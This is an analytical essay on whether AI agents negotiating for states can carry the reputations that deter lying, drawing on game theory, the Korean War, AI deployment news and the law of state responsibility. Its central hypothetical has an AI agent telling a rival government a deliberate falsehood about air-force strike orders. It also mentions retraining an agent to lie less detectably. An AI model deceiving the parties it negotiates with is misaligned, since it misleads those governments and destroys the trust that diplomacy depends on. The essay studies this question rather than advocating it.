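# Whether AI negotiating agents can carry the reputations that restrain lying between states

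## Lying between states and the AI agents that may speak for them

Governments negotiate largely by making claims the other side cannot immediately check, such as what they will accept, how long they can hold out, and whether they will fight. Scholars of international relations have long asked why anyone believes such claims, and one answer is reputation. If rivals catch a state lying, they are less likely to believe it in the next dispute, so most states usually have a reason to tell the truth. This explanation depends on the speaker persisting from one dispute to the next. Governments have begun to use AI in diplomatic work, and AI agents, software systems that can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, may not persist in that way.

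Suppose two states share a river, and the upstream one is about to fill a new dam. The downstream state negotiates through an AI agent, which tells the upstream negotiators that the downstream air force has standing orders to strike the dam if filling starts before June. No such orders exist, and the upstream government learns this a few days later from an intercepted message. The following week the downstream foreign ministry replaces the agent with a new version, which warns that the air force will strike if filling starts before July.

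The lie could damage the credibility of the downstream state, of only the retired version of the model, or of the company that trained it. If the company loses credibility, the damage might spread to a third government that uses the same model for its own talks. If the upstream government cannot decide who has lost credibility, it is hard to see what would have stopped the downstream state from lying.

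### Lies, bluffs and two kinds of reputation

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. If the agent had misread a genuine order, its statement would have been an honest error. A bluff is a threat to fight that the state making it does not intend to carry out, such as the threat against the dam. Bluffs are the main kind of lie in formal models of war and deterrence. If the downstream state falsely claimed that its harvest had failed, it would be lying but not bluffing.

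Much of diplomacy is cheap talk, meaning statements a government can make without spending or giving up anything. Moving bombers to a forward airfield costs money and leaves other places less well defended, so a government that doesn't intend to strike has some reason not to do it. But that government can say "we will strike" as easily as one that means it. Cheap talk therefore matters only if it changes what the hearer believes, and the hearer needs some reason to take it seriously.

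Game theorists find one such reason in the repeated game, a model in which the same kind of encounter recurs, so conduct today affects later payoffs. If the two river states were never going to deal with each other again, the downstream state could bluff without later consequences, but if they have to agree a filling schedule every spring for thirty years, it must weigh this spring's gain against twenty-nine springs in which its neighbour may ignore its warnings, including the true ones. The political scientist Anne Sartori built a formal model of deterrence on that trade-off.

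A reputation for honesty is the expectation, based on past conduct, that a speaker's next statement will be true. A reputation for resolve is the expectation that a state will fight rather than yield. People often confuse the two because an exposed bluff, in which a state said it would fight and did not, tends to damage both. But a state can have either without the other. If the downstream government announces that it will not go to war over the dam and then does not, it has been honest but has shown little resolve. If it promises peace and bombs the dam anyway, others will expect it to fight but will not trust its promises.

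The last basic term is the principal, the state on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, speaks. In the dam case, the principal is the downstream government. Distinguishing the principal from the agent helps establish who lied. If a ministry gives its ambassador a false briefing and the ambassador repeats it in good faith, the ministry has lied. This is probably easier to do with an AI agent, because the ministry controls most of what the agent reads and the agent has no personal contacts in the defence ministry with whom to check the briefing.

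### What an AI negotiating agent is

An AI negotiating agent is an AI system that exchanges statements and offers with the other side on behalf of a principal. A chatbot that helps a diplomat word an offer is a tool, however capable, because a person still decides what to send. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, hold that a system has more agency the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the better it adapts, and the less supervision it needs. They also stress that people still set the broad goals of current agents, which therefore extend human action by delegation. On that account, an agent always has a principal.

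Firms have already let such agents bargain. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* recounts how agents for Bank of New York Mellon and Microsoft negotiated a US Treasury trade. Microsoft's treasury department described the limits of an acceptable deal, the bank's software restricted what the agents could do and whom they could deal with, and humans approved the price the agents reached. Argumenty i Fakty's *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* describes a similar purchase of chemicals between a Russian and an Indian firm, worth tens of millions of roubles, which also had human approval at the end.

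Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further in an internal experiment called Project Deal. According to Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026), agents for 69 employees advertised goods, bargained and closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, without human intervention during the bargaining. Agents using the more capable of two Claude models closed about two more deals each on average, and the people they represented did not always notice the difference. These cases are weak evidence about lying between states, because a deceived firm can usually go to court, while a state that falls for a bluff usually cannot.

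Agents of this kind run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to produce text of its own. The model's weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that training adjusts. They stay fixed once training stops, and they determine how the model tends to respond to any input. Standing instructions are text that the operator places ahead of every conversation, setting out whom the agent represents, what it may concede and what it must not reveal. If the operator adds a line permitting the agent to exaggerate the air force's readiness, the agent becomes a different negotiator even though its weights are the same. A version of an agent is one fixed set of weights together with its standing instructions, and a change to either creates a new version.

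An agent's record of earlier talks is also separate from its weights. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built himself an AI assistant that stores facts from his documents and conversations and recalls them in later sessions. Raja Mohan, in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*, contrasts it with ordinary assistants, which forget everything between sessions. A ministry could pass such a record on to a new version or delete it. If it passed the record on, the new agent at the dam talks might know every word its predecessor said but share none of its habits. If it kept the weights and deleted the record, the other side would face an agent with the old habits and no memory of the lie.

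### Updating, copying, retraining and replacing

A ministry can do four things to an AI agent that it cannot do to an ambassador, or cannot do nearly as fast.

A state can update its agent to a newer version under the same name, and the other side may not notice. In September 2025 Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, announced a test in which ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a conversation when the subject turned sensitive. He said that the switching worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A negotiator facing an agent built that way could receive an assurance from one version and a clarification of it from another minutes later. The negotiator could ask which version was speaking, but would have to trust the answer.

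An AI negotiating agent can run as many copies at once. Every copy of a version starts with the same weights and instructions, so how one copy behaves under pressure in Geneva is good evidence of how another would behave under the same pressure in New York. Two ambassadors from the same foreign service are less alike. However, the copies become less alike as their conversations fill with different material, and an outsider needs some way to know that two agents are copies. Governments have begun to face a related problem at home. Aldane (2026) reports in *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* that Estonia plans to issue digital identities to AI agents so that it can track their decisions.

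A ministry can retrain its agent, which means adjusting the weights further, often by rewarding some behaviours and penalising others, until the agent's dispositions shift. People change too, but a ministry can't directly alter how readily an ambassador lies over a weekend. After the dam episode, the downstream ministry might retrain its agent to stop lying or to lie in ways that are harder to catch, and it would presumably make the same public statement in either case.

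A state can also replace its agent with a different model. The US State Department has already done this with its staff chatbot, StateChat, though not with a negotiator. By early 2026 StateChat ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed all government agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, and by March the department had moved StateChat to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under the same name, according to an internal document described in Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The new model knew less about recent events because its training data ended in May 2024, while the Claude model's ran to June 2025, according to an unnamed source in Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026).

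Those dates mean the State Department used the Claude model for no more than about nine months, since a model cannot be deployed before its training data ends. The department's human diplomats move every two or three years, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026), and Pérez-Hernández, in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, puts the usual rotation at three to four years.

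The reason for the swap matters at least as much as the speed. The order covered every agency, so it was not a response to anything StateChat had told anyone. If StateChat had been a negotiator, a foreign government could not have told whether Washington was disowning a false statement, hiding one, or changing suppliers. An ambassador's recall is ambiguous too, but the episode follows the ambassador to the next post, and fear of that may lead the ambassador to refuse to lie. This deterrent does not apply to an AI version that is retired when it is replaced.

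### What governments use AI for in diplomacy

As of late 2026, governments' documented uses of AI in diplomacy are mostly office work. StateChat, the US State Department's AI tool, had more than 62,000 users by June 2026, at 98% of US diplomatic posts, according to a department playbook summarised in MeriTalk's *State Dept. Releases GenAI Playbook* (2026). Staff use it to speed up research and drafting, according to the Technology Modernization Fund, the US government fund that helped pay for it. In April 2026 Amy Ritualo, the department's acting chief data and AI officer, described it as "at an exploration stage" with agents, and her example of a promising task was the paperwork of moving diplomats' families between countries. FedScoop reported that she ruled out letting agents make foreign policy decisions, though the department might use them to stress-test policies. The playbook, dated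 July 2026, describes plans for agents that check related cables and suggest formatting while a diplomat writes, according to International Business Times UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026).

Some documented uses of AI are closer to negotiation itself. Kirill Dmitriev, the Kremlin envoy who has dealt with Washington over the war in Ukraine, told a Russian AI conference that AI helps to prepare for negotiations. TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* reports that he described asking a model to sketch a diplomatic agreement and then rework the text to better reflect Russia's position. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* notes that he did not say whether he had done this for the Ukraine talks. Governments also use AI to model negotiating scenarios and look for areas of compromise,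 according to a Bloomberg column by Karishma Vaswani relayed in Investor.bg's *АІ може да анализира кризи, но не можа да договаря мир*. Her concrete examples are more modest: the State Department translating and summarising documents, and the United Nations gathering the views of thousands of Libyans during the peace process of late 2020.

Other uses are still proposed or in development. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) recommends that the State Department build negotiation modelling and predictive dashboards. Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat, suggests rehearsing a draft resolution against agents trained on other delegations' voting records, and the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* (2024) suggests practice sessions against avatars of rival officials. The centre's MOVE 37 research project is developing tools for human negotiators. At a panel on the project in February 2026,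 the researcher Charlie Posniak listed deliberate misrepresentation by the parties among the technical problems that such tools have yet to handle (Digital Watch, *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management*, 2026). In *AI as Strategist* (2026), Mazarr imagines national AI models playing strategy mostly against one another, which he presents as a radical future.

No state is publicly known to have let an AI system exchange offers or assurances with another state on its behalf. The closest case is Victoria Shi, the AI-generated spokesperson that Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced in May 2024 to read out official statements. *Ukraine unveils world's first AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson* (Panorama.am, 2024), citing the Guardian, reports that the ministry said the statements would be "written and verified by real people" and that AI supplied only the visual part.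 Any lie in those statements would therefore be the ministry's.

The lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that none exists, because secret talks would not show up in the news. Still, the officials who talk most freely about their AI tools also insist on keeping people in charge. Dmitriev said in AzerNEWS's *Dmitriev* that leaving everything to AI would be "very dangerous for the world", and Balakrishnan warned the UN Security Council that diplomacy has always assumed another human on the other side.

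### Four positions

The dam case is therefore hypothetical, so any answer has to rely on theory, the record of human diplomacy and experiments with AI systems. There are four main positions.

One view is that the state carries the reputation whoever speaks for it. The upstream government should hold the lie against its neighbour as if an ambassador had told it, much as a state can be responsible under international law for the acts of its representatives. Another view is that replaceable agents weaken the penalty for lying, because the ministry can blame a version that no longer exists and the upstream government cannot be sure how much the old version's conduct reveals about the new one. A more hopeful view is that copied agents could earn firmer reputations than diplomats do, since thousands of conversations with identical copies would build a longer and more uniform record than any ambassador's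 career. The last view is that states could use a substitute for reputation. A state would promise that its agent will not assert what it believes false, though the agent may decline to answer, and would give the other side evidence for this that does not rest on the state's own word.

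## How a reputation for honesty restrains a state

All four positions assume that a state loses something when a rival catches it lying. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, worked out what it loses and how that loss can keep a state mostly honest. The states in her model lack much of what people usually credit with keeping diplomats truthful. They have no scruples, answer to no voters, and face no direct penalty for what they say. When they tell the truth, they do so because they will want the other side to believe them later.

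### One dispute, step by step

The model has a challenger, which wants to change the status quo, and a defender, which wants to keep it. In the dam case, the upstream government is the challenger and the downstream government is the defender. They face each other in an endless series of disputes. At the start of each dispute, each state gets a new random value for the issue, anywhere from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely, and knows only its own. The values are new each time, so a government that would go to war over this spring's filling schedule may hardly care about next spring's.

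The challenger first presses its claim, and the defender either threatens to fight or gives way. If the defender threatens, the challenger decides whether to attack or drop the matter, and if it attacks, the defender decides whether to fight. The state that ends up with the issue gets its full value, and the other gets nothing. War reduces each side's payoff by T, and the challenger wins it with probability p, so a defender that values the issue at v has an expected payoff of (1 − p)v − T from fighting.

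If the two states were going to have only one dispute, every defender would make a threat, including one that valued the issue at .01, because the threat might work and would do the defender no harm. The challenger would know this and ignore the threat.

When disputes repeat, the challenger treats the defender's threats as informative unless it has recently caught the defender bluffing. It catches a bluff when the defender threatens, the challenger attacks anyway and the defender gives way. The challenger then ignores whatever the defender says in the next two disputes, after which it starts listening again.

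Let C stand for what the defender loses by this, in today's value: how much worse it expects to do over those two disputes, with later losses counting for less than earlier ones. (The symbol C and the algebra that follows are a rearrangement of Sartori's equations 4 and 5, not a quotation from them.)

Take a defender that has threatened and now faces an attack. Fighting brings it (1 − p)v − T. Giving way brings it nothing on the issue and costs it C. It fights if (1 − p)v − T is greater than −C, which happens when v is above

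m = (T − C)/(1 − p).

Now go back a step, to a defender with a value below m. It knows that it would give way under attack, so any threat it makes is a bluff. Let j be the share of challengers that a threat deters. The bluff keeps the issue with probability j and costs C with probability 1 − j, so it is worth jv − (1 − j)C. Conceding honestly is worth zero. The defender bluffs if v is above

l = C(1 − j)/j.

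In Sartori's example, war does each side damage of .1, a tenth of the most the issue could be worth, and both sides are equally likely to win.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | cost of war to each side | .10 |
| p | chance that the challenger wins a war | .50 |
| C | what a defender loses, in today's value, when the challenger exposes its bluff | about .025 |
| l | value above which a defender threatens | .11 |
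| m | value above which a defender that has threatened will fight | .15 |
| j | value below which a challenger drops its claim after a threat, and so the share of challengers that threats deter | .19 |
| q | value above which a defender will fight while the challenger is ignoring its words | .20 |
| o | share of challengers that stay out while they are ignoring the defender's words | .13 |

A defender that values the issue at .05 concedes, because a bluff would gain it .19 × .05, or about .010, against an expected loss of .81 × .025, or about .020. A defender that values the issue at .13 bluffs, because the gain rises to about .025 while the expected loss is still .020. A defender that values it at .17 threatens and is prepared to fight. Fighting is worth .5 × .17 − .1, or −.015, but it would lose .025 by giving way after the threat. Defenders with values between .15 and .20 thus fight over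 issues that don't justify a war, only to avoid the loss of credibility that follows a caught bluff.

A threat modestly raises the challenger's estimate of the chance that the defender's value is above .15. Before the defender replies, that chance is .85. Defenders with values below .11 would have conceded, so a threat rules them out and raises the chance to .85/.89, or about .955. The other 4.5% of threats are bluffs, but threats are reliable enough to make challengers with values below .19 drop their claims.

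Once a defender has been caught bluffing, a challenger learns nothing from its threats. The challenger knows only that there is a .80 chance that the defender values the issue above .20 and will fight. A challenger that values the issue at c and attacks therefore has a .2 chance of taking it unopposed and a .8 chance of a war worth .5c − .1. Its expected payoff from attacking is .6c − .08, which is negative for any c below about .13. So 13% of challengers stay out, compared with 19% when threats are credible.

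On MIT's *Research & Publications* page, Sartori warns that the mathematics in the article contains typographical errors and refers technical readers to the appendix of her later book. The figures in the example are still consistent with one another. Solving the formula for m gives C = .025 and solving the formula for l gives .026, a difference that rounding explains. Working forwards from the punishment gives about the same value. Averaged over all the values it might draw, a defender can expect about .22 from a dispute in which the challenger listens to it and about .205 from one in which the challenger doesn't. Losing roughly .015 in each of two disputes, with each dispute counting nine-tenths as much as the one before, adds up to about .026.

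These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real states, but they show that a small penalty can be enough to stop bluffing. If C were zero, l would be zero as well, and every defender would threaten, even those unwilling to fight. If C were .033, about one-thirtieth of the largest possible stake, l and m would meet at about .133, and nobody would bluff. Anything that lets a state escape part of C, such as blaming a speaker it has since replaced, could therefore have a large effect on bluffing.

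### Why disbelief is rational

After a defender is caught bluffing, the challenger ignores its threats in the next dispute, even though they might be true. A second bluff would then do the defender no further harm, so it can threaten whether or not it values the disputed issue enough to fight. Its threats therefore no longer show whether it will fight, and the challenger loses nothing by ignoring them. The defender suffers because its true warnings fail along with its false ones.

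Threats regain their meaning once the two disputes have passed, although the defender is the same state and the challenger has learned nothing lasting about its character. States in Sartori's model do not differ in honesty. Any state would bluff if it drew a value between .11 and .15, and would concede if it drew a lower one. A reputation, in her sense, is what both sides currently expect of threats, given recent events.

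Reputation works differently in the standard account of deterrence against a series of rivals, which goes back to 1982 papers by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts. There, a defender either prefers fighting to yielding or doesn't, and this never changes. If it yields once, every later rival knows that it prefers yielding. Because reputation in this account is evidence about a fixed type, a change of speaker would raise the question of whether the new speaker is of the same type. In Sartori's model, the effect would depend on whether both sides expect the two disputes of disbelief to continue after the speaker changes.

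That dependence on expectations is also the model's weak point. What follows a caught bluff could just as well last forever. If the challenger never listens, the defender never has a reason to be honest, and neither can do better by changing its conduct alone. Models of cheap talk generally have an equilibrium like this, called babbling, in which talk means nothing. Two governments could not work out from the mathematics that they should play the more informative equilibrium, or that the punishment should last for two disputes rather than one or ten. Sartori showed that honest diplomacy is possible between selfish states, but finding out whether any actual pair of states has managed it requires evidence.

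Many scholars have doubted that states can believe what their adversaries tell them. Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped the study of deterrence, thought words "not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary". Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, quotes that line and reads the work of James Fearon, a leading theorist of war, as suggesting that costless signals have no effect on relations between states.

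Laboratory subjects pay attention to what an opponent says it will do, at least at first. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had students play a game in which a defender faces a known number of potential entrants, one after another. Chance made the defender either strong, so that it always preferred to fight, or weak, so that it preferred to yield. Each entrant could see how the defender had treated earlier entrants. In one version, the defender also sent each entrant a message saying whether it would fight.

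In Tingley and Walter's experiment, defenders could send entrants private threats. Each entrant met the defender only once, so no later entrant could punish a false threat. Theory predicts that every defender will send the threat and every entrant will ignore it. Defenders almost always threatened, but entrants in the early rounds were more likely to back down after a threat, and defenders who had issued threats were more likely to fight. Tingley and Walter suggest that inexperienced or incompetent players may change the incentives for everyone else.

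This is fairly good evidence that people don't start out in the babbling equilibrium, though the subjects were undergraduates, and Tingley and Walter caution against generalising to national leaders. It doesn't test Sartori's mechanism, because nobody in the experiment could catch a lie and act on it later. An earlier experiment that Tingley and Walter describe comes closer to testing it. Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003) let bargainers talk before dividing a sum of money, and found that liars did better in the short term but that their partners later punished them. This matches the sequence in Sartori's model, though the stakes were small and no military force was involved. In two other experiments where the players' interests clashed, cheap talk made little difference to how people played, so the laboratory evidence is mixed.

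### Whether something else keeps threats honest

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon argued that a leader who threatens force in public and then backs down is punished at home. Theorists call this punishment an audience cost. Leaders who expect it will avoid making empty threats, and foreign governments know this, which makes such leaders' threats more credible. On this view, fear of punishment by their own citizens does more to keep leaders from bluffing than the rival state's memory does.

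Sartori concluded that audience costs are unnecessary for signalling, but she didn't claim that they don't exist. Some data on disputes fit Fearon's idea. Signorino and Tarar (2006) found that democratic defenders were more likely than others to fight for the states under their protection, as one would expect if backing down did more political damage to democratic leaders. That finding doesn't show that audience costs caused the difference, since democracies may protect states they care more about.

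Audience costs also can't explain why governments believe what they hear in private. Much negotiation is secret, and a leader whose citizens never learn of a threat can withdraw it without embarrassment at home. Withdrawing it can still damage the leader's reputation with the other government, because that government always hears the threat.

Trager opens with an example that neither explanation accounts for. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately, and very delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The German public did not hear this answer, and its wording was so noncommittal that Germany had hardly put its reputation at stake. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

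Trager explains this by arguing that a state that hears a serious threat may arm, look for new allies or strike first, so a government that doesn't mean its threat has little reason to risk those reactions. Germany's hint was believable because it put German relations with Russia at risk. If he is right, some statements would still be credible even if reputations for honesty disappeared, but only those that damage the relationship. A false claim about a harvest might not do so. Trager also thinks the historical record shows that states' concern with appearing true to their commitments has been an important force.

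### Whether caught bluffers lose credibility

Sartori's main historical case is China's failure to deter the United States in Korea. In 1949 and 1950 the new Communist government repeatedly declared that it would take Taiwan. After President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in June 1950, Beijing repeated the promise but did not act on it. In early October Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, warned that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the former border between North and South Korea. American officials thought he was bluffing. American troops crossed, Chinese troops entered Korea later that month, and the fighting went on until 1953.

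On Sartori's reading, China had lost its credibility over Taiwan and could not regain it in time for a true warning to be believed. The case closely fits the model, in which a state that has lost its credibility may be disbelieved even when its threat is honest.

Other explanations fit the episode too. American commanders thought the Chinese army was too weak to intervene effectively and that the best time for it to do so had passed. The two governments had no diplomatic relations, so Zhou gave the message to K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador in Beijing. Truman wrote in his memoirs that Panikkar was too close to the Chinese Communists to count as impartial. Distrust of Panikkar alone might have led Washington to dismiss the warning, even if Taiwan had played no part. Because several causes could each explain the outcome, the episode is weak evidence for any one of them.

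Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) helps with that problem by testing the model's implications on a larger set of cases, militarised disputes between 1816 and 1993. It examines whether a defender's record affects how its adversary responds to the defender's statements, which states start disputes, and which try to deter at all. It also examines the role of the military balance. As Tingley and Walter summarise the result, diplomacy could change an adversary's mind about fighting, but only if the sender had already invested heavily in its credibility through the costly use of force.

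That summary doesn't fit well with Sartori's own emphasis. She holds that a state can build credibility not only through military strength but also by conceding openly when it doesn't intend to fight. A state that threatens and then fights shows both that its threat was true and that it is willing to fight. If past fighting accounts for most of the effect in the data, the tests may be measuring a reputation for resolve as much as one for honesty.

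Dispute records also don't show intentions. A historian can see that a state threatened force and then yielded, but it is usually much harder to establish whether the state was lying or meant the threat and lost its nerve.

Fearon (2002) raised a problem that affects nearly all tests of deterrence. When a defender's threats become more credible, challengers that only mildly want what is at stake stop coming forward, and those that still do are prepared to fight. A researcher who counts only open crises will then see the more credible defender's threats fail more often. Checking which states start disputes, as Sartori did, is a sensible response, though it still misses disputes that nobody thought worth starting.

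### Whether the past matters at all

Some scholars doubt that governments infer much from each other's past conduct of any kind. Ted Hopf, in *Peripheral Visions* (1994), studied how Soviet leaders interpreted American defeats in the Third World and found that they seldom concluded that the United States would be weak elsewhere. Jonathan Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), argued from crises before the First World War that observers attribute conduct to character only when they dislike it. They welcome an adversary's backing down and attribute it to circumstances, so the adversary gains no reputation for weakness. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), held that leaders in a crisis look at the other side's present power and interests and largely ignore its history.

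Most of this concerns resolve, and much of it does not bear on Sartori's theory. The American defeats that Hopf studied were not exposed lies. Mercer's argument is about whether observers infer a lasting character, but the hearer in Sartori's model only needs to recognise that, for now, the speaker has nothing to lose by bluffing.

Press's work comes closer, because one of his cases involves repeated empty threats. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin. The deadline passed without consequence, and in 1961 he issued another. If bluffers lost credibility when caught, American and British officials would have taken the later threats less seriously. Press found that they took them more seriously as Soviet nuclear strength grew.

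A defender of Sartori could answer that officials may have discounted Khrushchev's words while growing more afraid of Soviet power for other reasons. In the model, too, a challenger that ignores a threat still estimates the chance of war from everything else it knows, which was .80 in the worked example. This answer is coherent, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a state with growing power can lose its reputation for honesty without any visible effect.

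Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo gave the fullest reply to the sceptics in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They argued that it makes no sense to set reputation against interests, because past conduct is one of the main ways a government judges another state's interests. They also argued that the sceptics had looked for the effects of reputation at the wrong stage. Once a crisis is under way, troop movements and diplomatic messages supply fresh information, and history counts for less. Their War on the Rocks article *What American Credibility Myth?* explains that before a crisis, a leader considering a challenge can't probe openly without revealing his intentions, so the other side's record is more useful. Their statistical tests therefore examined whether disputes began, and found a strong relationship between a country's past actions and its chance of facing a new dispute.

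Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, one of the sceptics, agreed in a reply in War on the Rocks that a state's record of past behaviour probably influences potential adversaries. But she denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another.

The evidence that past conduct matters is fairly strong, but the best of it concerns resolve. The closest large body of evidence on keeping one's word comes from alliances. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note in War on the Rocks that governments seek out states that have honoured their alliance commitments and give them better terms than they give states that have broken theirs. They also mention research that found evidence of reputations for honesty specifically. An alliance promise is not a threat, and breaking one doesn't prove that the promise was a lie, but other governments then give less weight to the state's next commitment, which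 is the kind of penalty Sartori's theory requires.

Breaking a promise doesn't automatically damage a state's reputation. LeVeck and Narang argue in *How International Reputation Matters* (2017) that a past violation is a useful signal only when it separates reliable allies from unreliable ones. If even a reliable state would have broken its promise in the same circumstances, others learn little about the state from the breach. The same reasoning should apply to bluffs, so a government caught bluffing could try the excuse that even a reliable state would have bluffed in its position.

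Sartori's working paper *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (2016) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. In her model, a state's resolve carries over only partly from one dispute to the next, and the challenger can change between disputes. Reputations for resolve fail to form when resolve is too changeable, because a state's past conduct is then a poor guide to what it will do now. They form more readily when the same two states expect to meet again, because the challenger also gains from learning what its opponent is like and will take more risks to find out. This matches the empirical work, in which past conduct has its clearest effects between the same adversaries or within the same region. A record should therefore count most between states like two neighbours who must agree a filling schedule every spring.

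## The case that the state carries the reputation, whoever speaks for it

The simplest account is that the downstream state lied about the air force's orders, because it commands the air force and decides whether to strike the dam, whichever version of the agent it sends to the talks. On this view an AI negotiating agent is another messenger, and replacing it should not change how much the upstream government believes what it is told the following week.

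Formal theory supports this view. The defender in Sartori's model is a state, and nothing in the model depends on who delivers its threats, so changing the spokesman would not by itself undo the damage of a caught bluff. Most scholars also attribute reputations to states. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, classified 42 prominent works on reputation and found that 69% attributed it to the country and 21% to the leader. The rest were unclear or named something else.

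Diplomatic practice also suggests that a state's reputation belongs to the state rather than to its ambassador. Two states that must agree a filling schedule every spring for thirty years will each go through about ten ambassadors if postings last three years. If a state's record disappeared with each ambassador, any government could clear its record by making a routine replacement, and its threats would be least credible just before an ambassador was due to leave. Governments don't appear to discount each other's records or threats in this way.

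That habit matters because the punishment in Sartori's model depends on what both sides expect. If the upstream government expects to go on disbelieving its neighbour after a change of agent, and the neighbour knows this, neither gains by behaving differently on its own. The two governments already follow this arrangement with ambassadors. The upstream government also has a good reason to continue it, because if it forgave a lie whenever the speaker changed, its neighbour would change speakers after every lie.

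The models are equally consistent with everyone expecting a fresh start with each new agent, so they show that a state can carry its reputation from one agent to the next, but not that it will.

### The warning that came through Panikkar

The Korean case from 1950 offers a partial test, because China's warnings reached Washington by more than one route. American leaders may have dismissed the warning that Zhou Enlai sent through the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, in early October because they distrusted Panikkar. If that had been the whole problem, they should have been more likely to believe a warning straight from the Chinese government. Sartori points out that they also disbelieved threats that came directly from Beijing. A few days before the message through Panikkar, Zhou had said in a public speech that China would not tolerate the invasion of a neighbour.

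This supports the idea that the Americans were discounting China rather than its messenger, but the comparison is imperfect. The public speech was vaguer than the private message, so officials could more easily take it for propaganda. Those who thought the Chinese army too weak to intervene would have dismissed a warning however it arrived.

Panikkar was also an unusual messenger. He worked for India, and the Americans believed he had sympathies of his own, so they had reason to ask whether he was reporting Zhou accurately. They would have had less reason to doubt the report of a Chinese ambassador, whom Beijing would have chosen and instructed. An AI agent might fall somewhere between the two. If the downstream ministry bought its agent from a company in a third country, then besides any doubts about the state itself, the upstream government could wonder whether a threat reflected the ministry's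 intentions or how the company had trained the agent.

### When an agent's act counts as the state's

International lawyers have had to decide when a state must answer for what someone else did on its behalf. Their main text on this question is the Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not binding, but states and courts widely accept them as an authoritative statement of customary law.

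*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper on agents designed to refuse actions that would breach a chosen treaty, sets out the relevant articles on state responsibility. A state answers for the conduct of its own organs under Article 4, and for bodies it empowers to exercise governmental authority under Article 5. Under Article 7, it answers for them even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they were acting in their official capacity. The state would therefore still answer for an ambassador's unauthorised lie at the dam talks. Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and Article 11 covers conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts. None of these rules requires proof of bad intent.

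The difficulty with AI comes from the Commission's commentary, which requires "some action or omission" by people before anything counts as a state's act. Some lawyers conclude that a state isn't currently responsible for what an autonomous system does by itself. If they are right and the system isn't a legal person either, nobody is responsible for its acts. *Treaty-Following AI* calls this a responsibility gap.

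The article's answer is that "some" human action doesn't mean only human action. People deploy an agent, configure it and give it instructions, and that may be enough. The article then argues that a state can be responsible for its agent even if no law gives the agent a status of its own:

- The agent may be an organ of the state in practice, because it is completely dependent on the state. The International Court of Justice developed this test in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. An agent probably meets it, since it stops running when the state stops paying for its computing power.
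- The state may have effective control of the agent under Article 8, because it writes the instructions and can halt the agent at any moment.
- The state may adopt the agent's conduct under Article 11, though it is unclear whether a state can do this in advance or only after a particular act.

The article acknowledges a problem with the argument from effective control. If an agent does something its principal never wanted, it is unclear in what sense the principal controlled it. The reply is that states control people by threatening consequences, but control an AI agent by being able to switch it off. This kind of control works quite well for an agent halfway through a long cyber operation. It works less well for speech, because by the time the ministry notices a false threat and halts the agent, the upstream government has already heard it.

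The article doesn't deal with AI systems that negotiate treaties, so applying it to the dam talks is an extension, though it seems a fairly safe one. When a ministry sends an agent to speak for it, people there have chosen the agent, written its instructions and told the other side to treat it as a representative. Deciding who was responsible would be much harder if an anonymous AI system attacked a power grid. The article also opposes giving AI agents legal personality under international law, partly because this would separate an agent from the state that deployed it and make it less clear who was responsible.

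Even if the lie counts as the downstream state's, the law may not punish it. International law has no general ban on lying in negotiations. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw its consent to a treaty if another party's fraud induced it to sign, and the United Nations Charter prohibits threats of unlawful force. If a false claim about a failed harvest led to no treaty, it would probably fall under neither rule. The upstream government can therefore use the law to decide whose statement it heard, but the main penalty for the lie still has to come from what that government believes next time. *Treaty-Following AI* argues similarly that even if a state weren't legally responsible for its agents' treaty breaches, it would still face political consequences, provided other states could tell whose agents they were.

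### Whether reputations follow leaders or countries

Evidence on how observers assign reputations is better for leaders and countries than for messengers. Renshon and colleagues studied leaders and countries in two survey experiments. They measured reputation as how much more likely respondents thought a country was to stand firm if it had stood firm in the past than if it had backed down. The part of that difference that remains after a change of leader is the country's reputation, and any extra difference when the same leader is still in office is the leader's.

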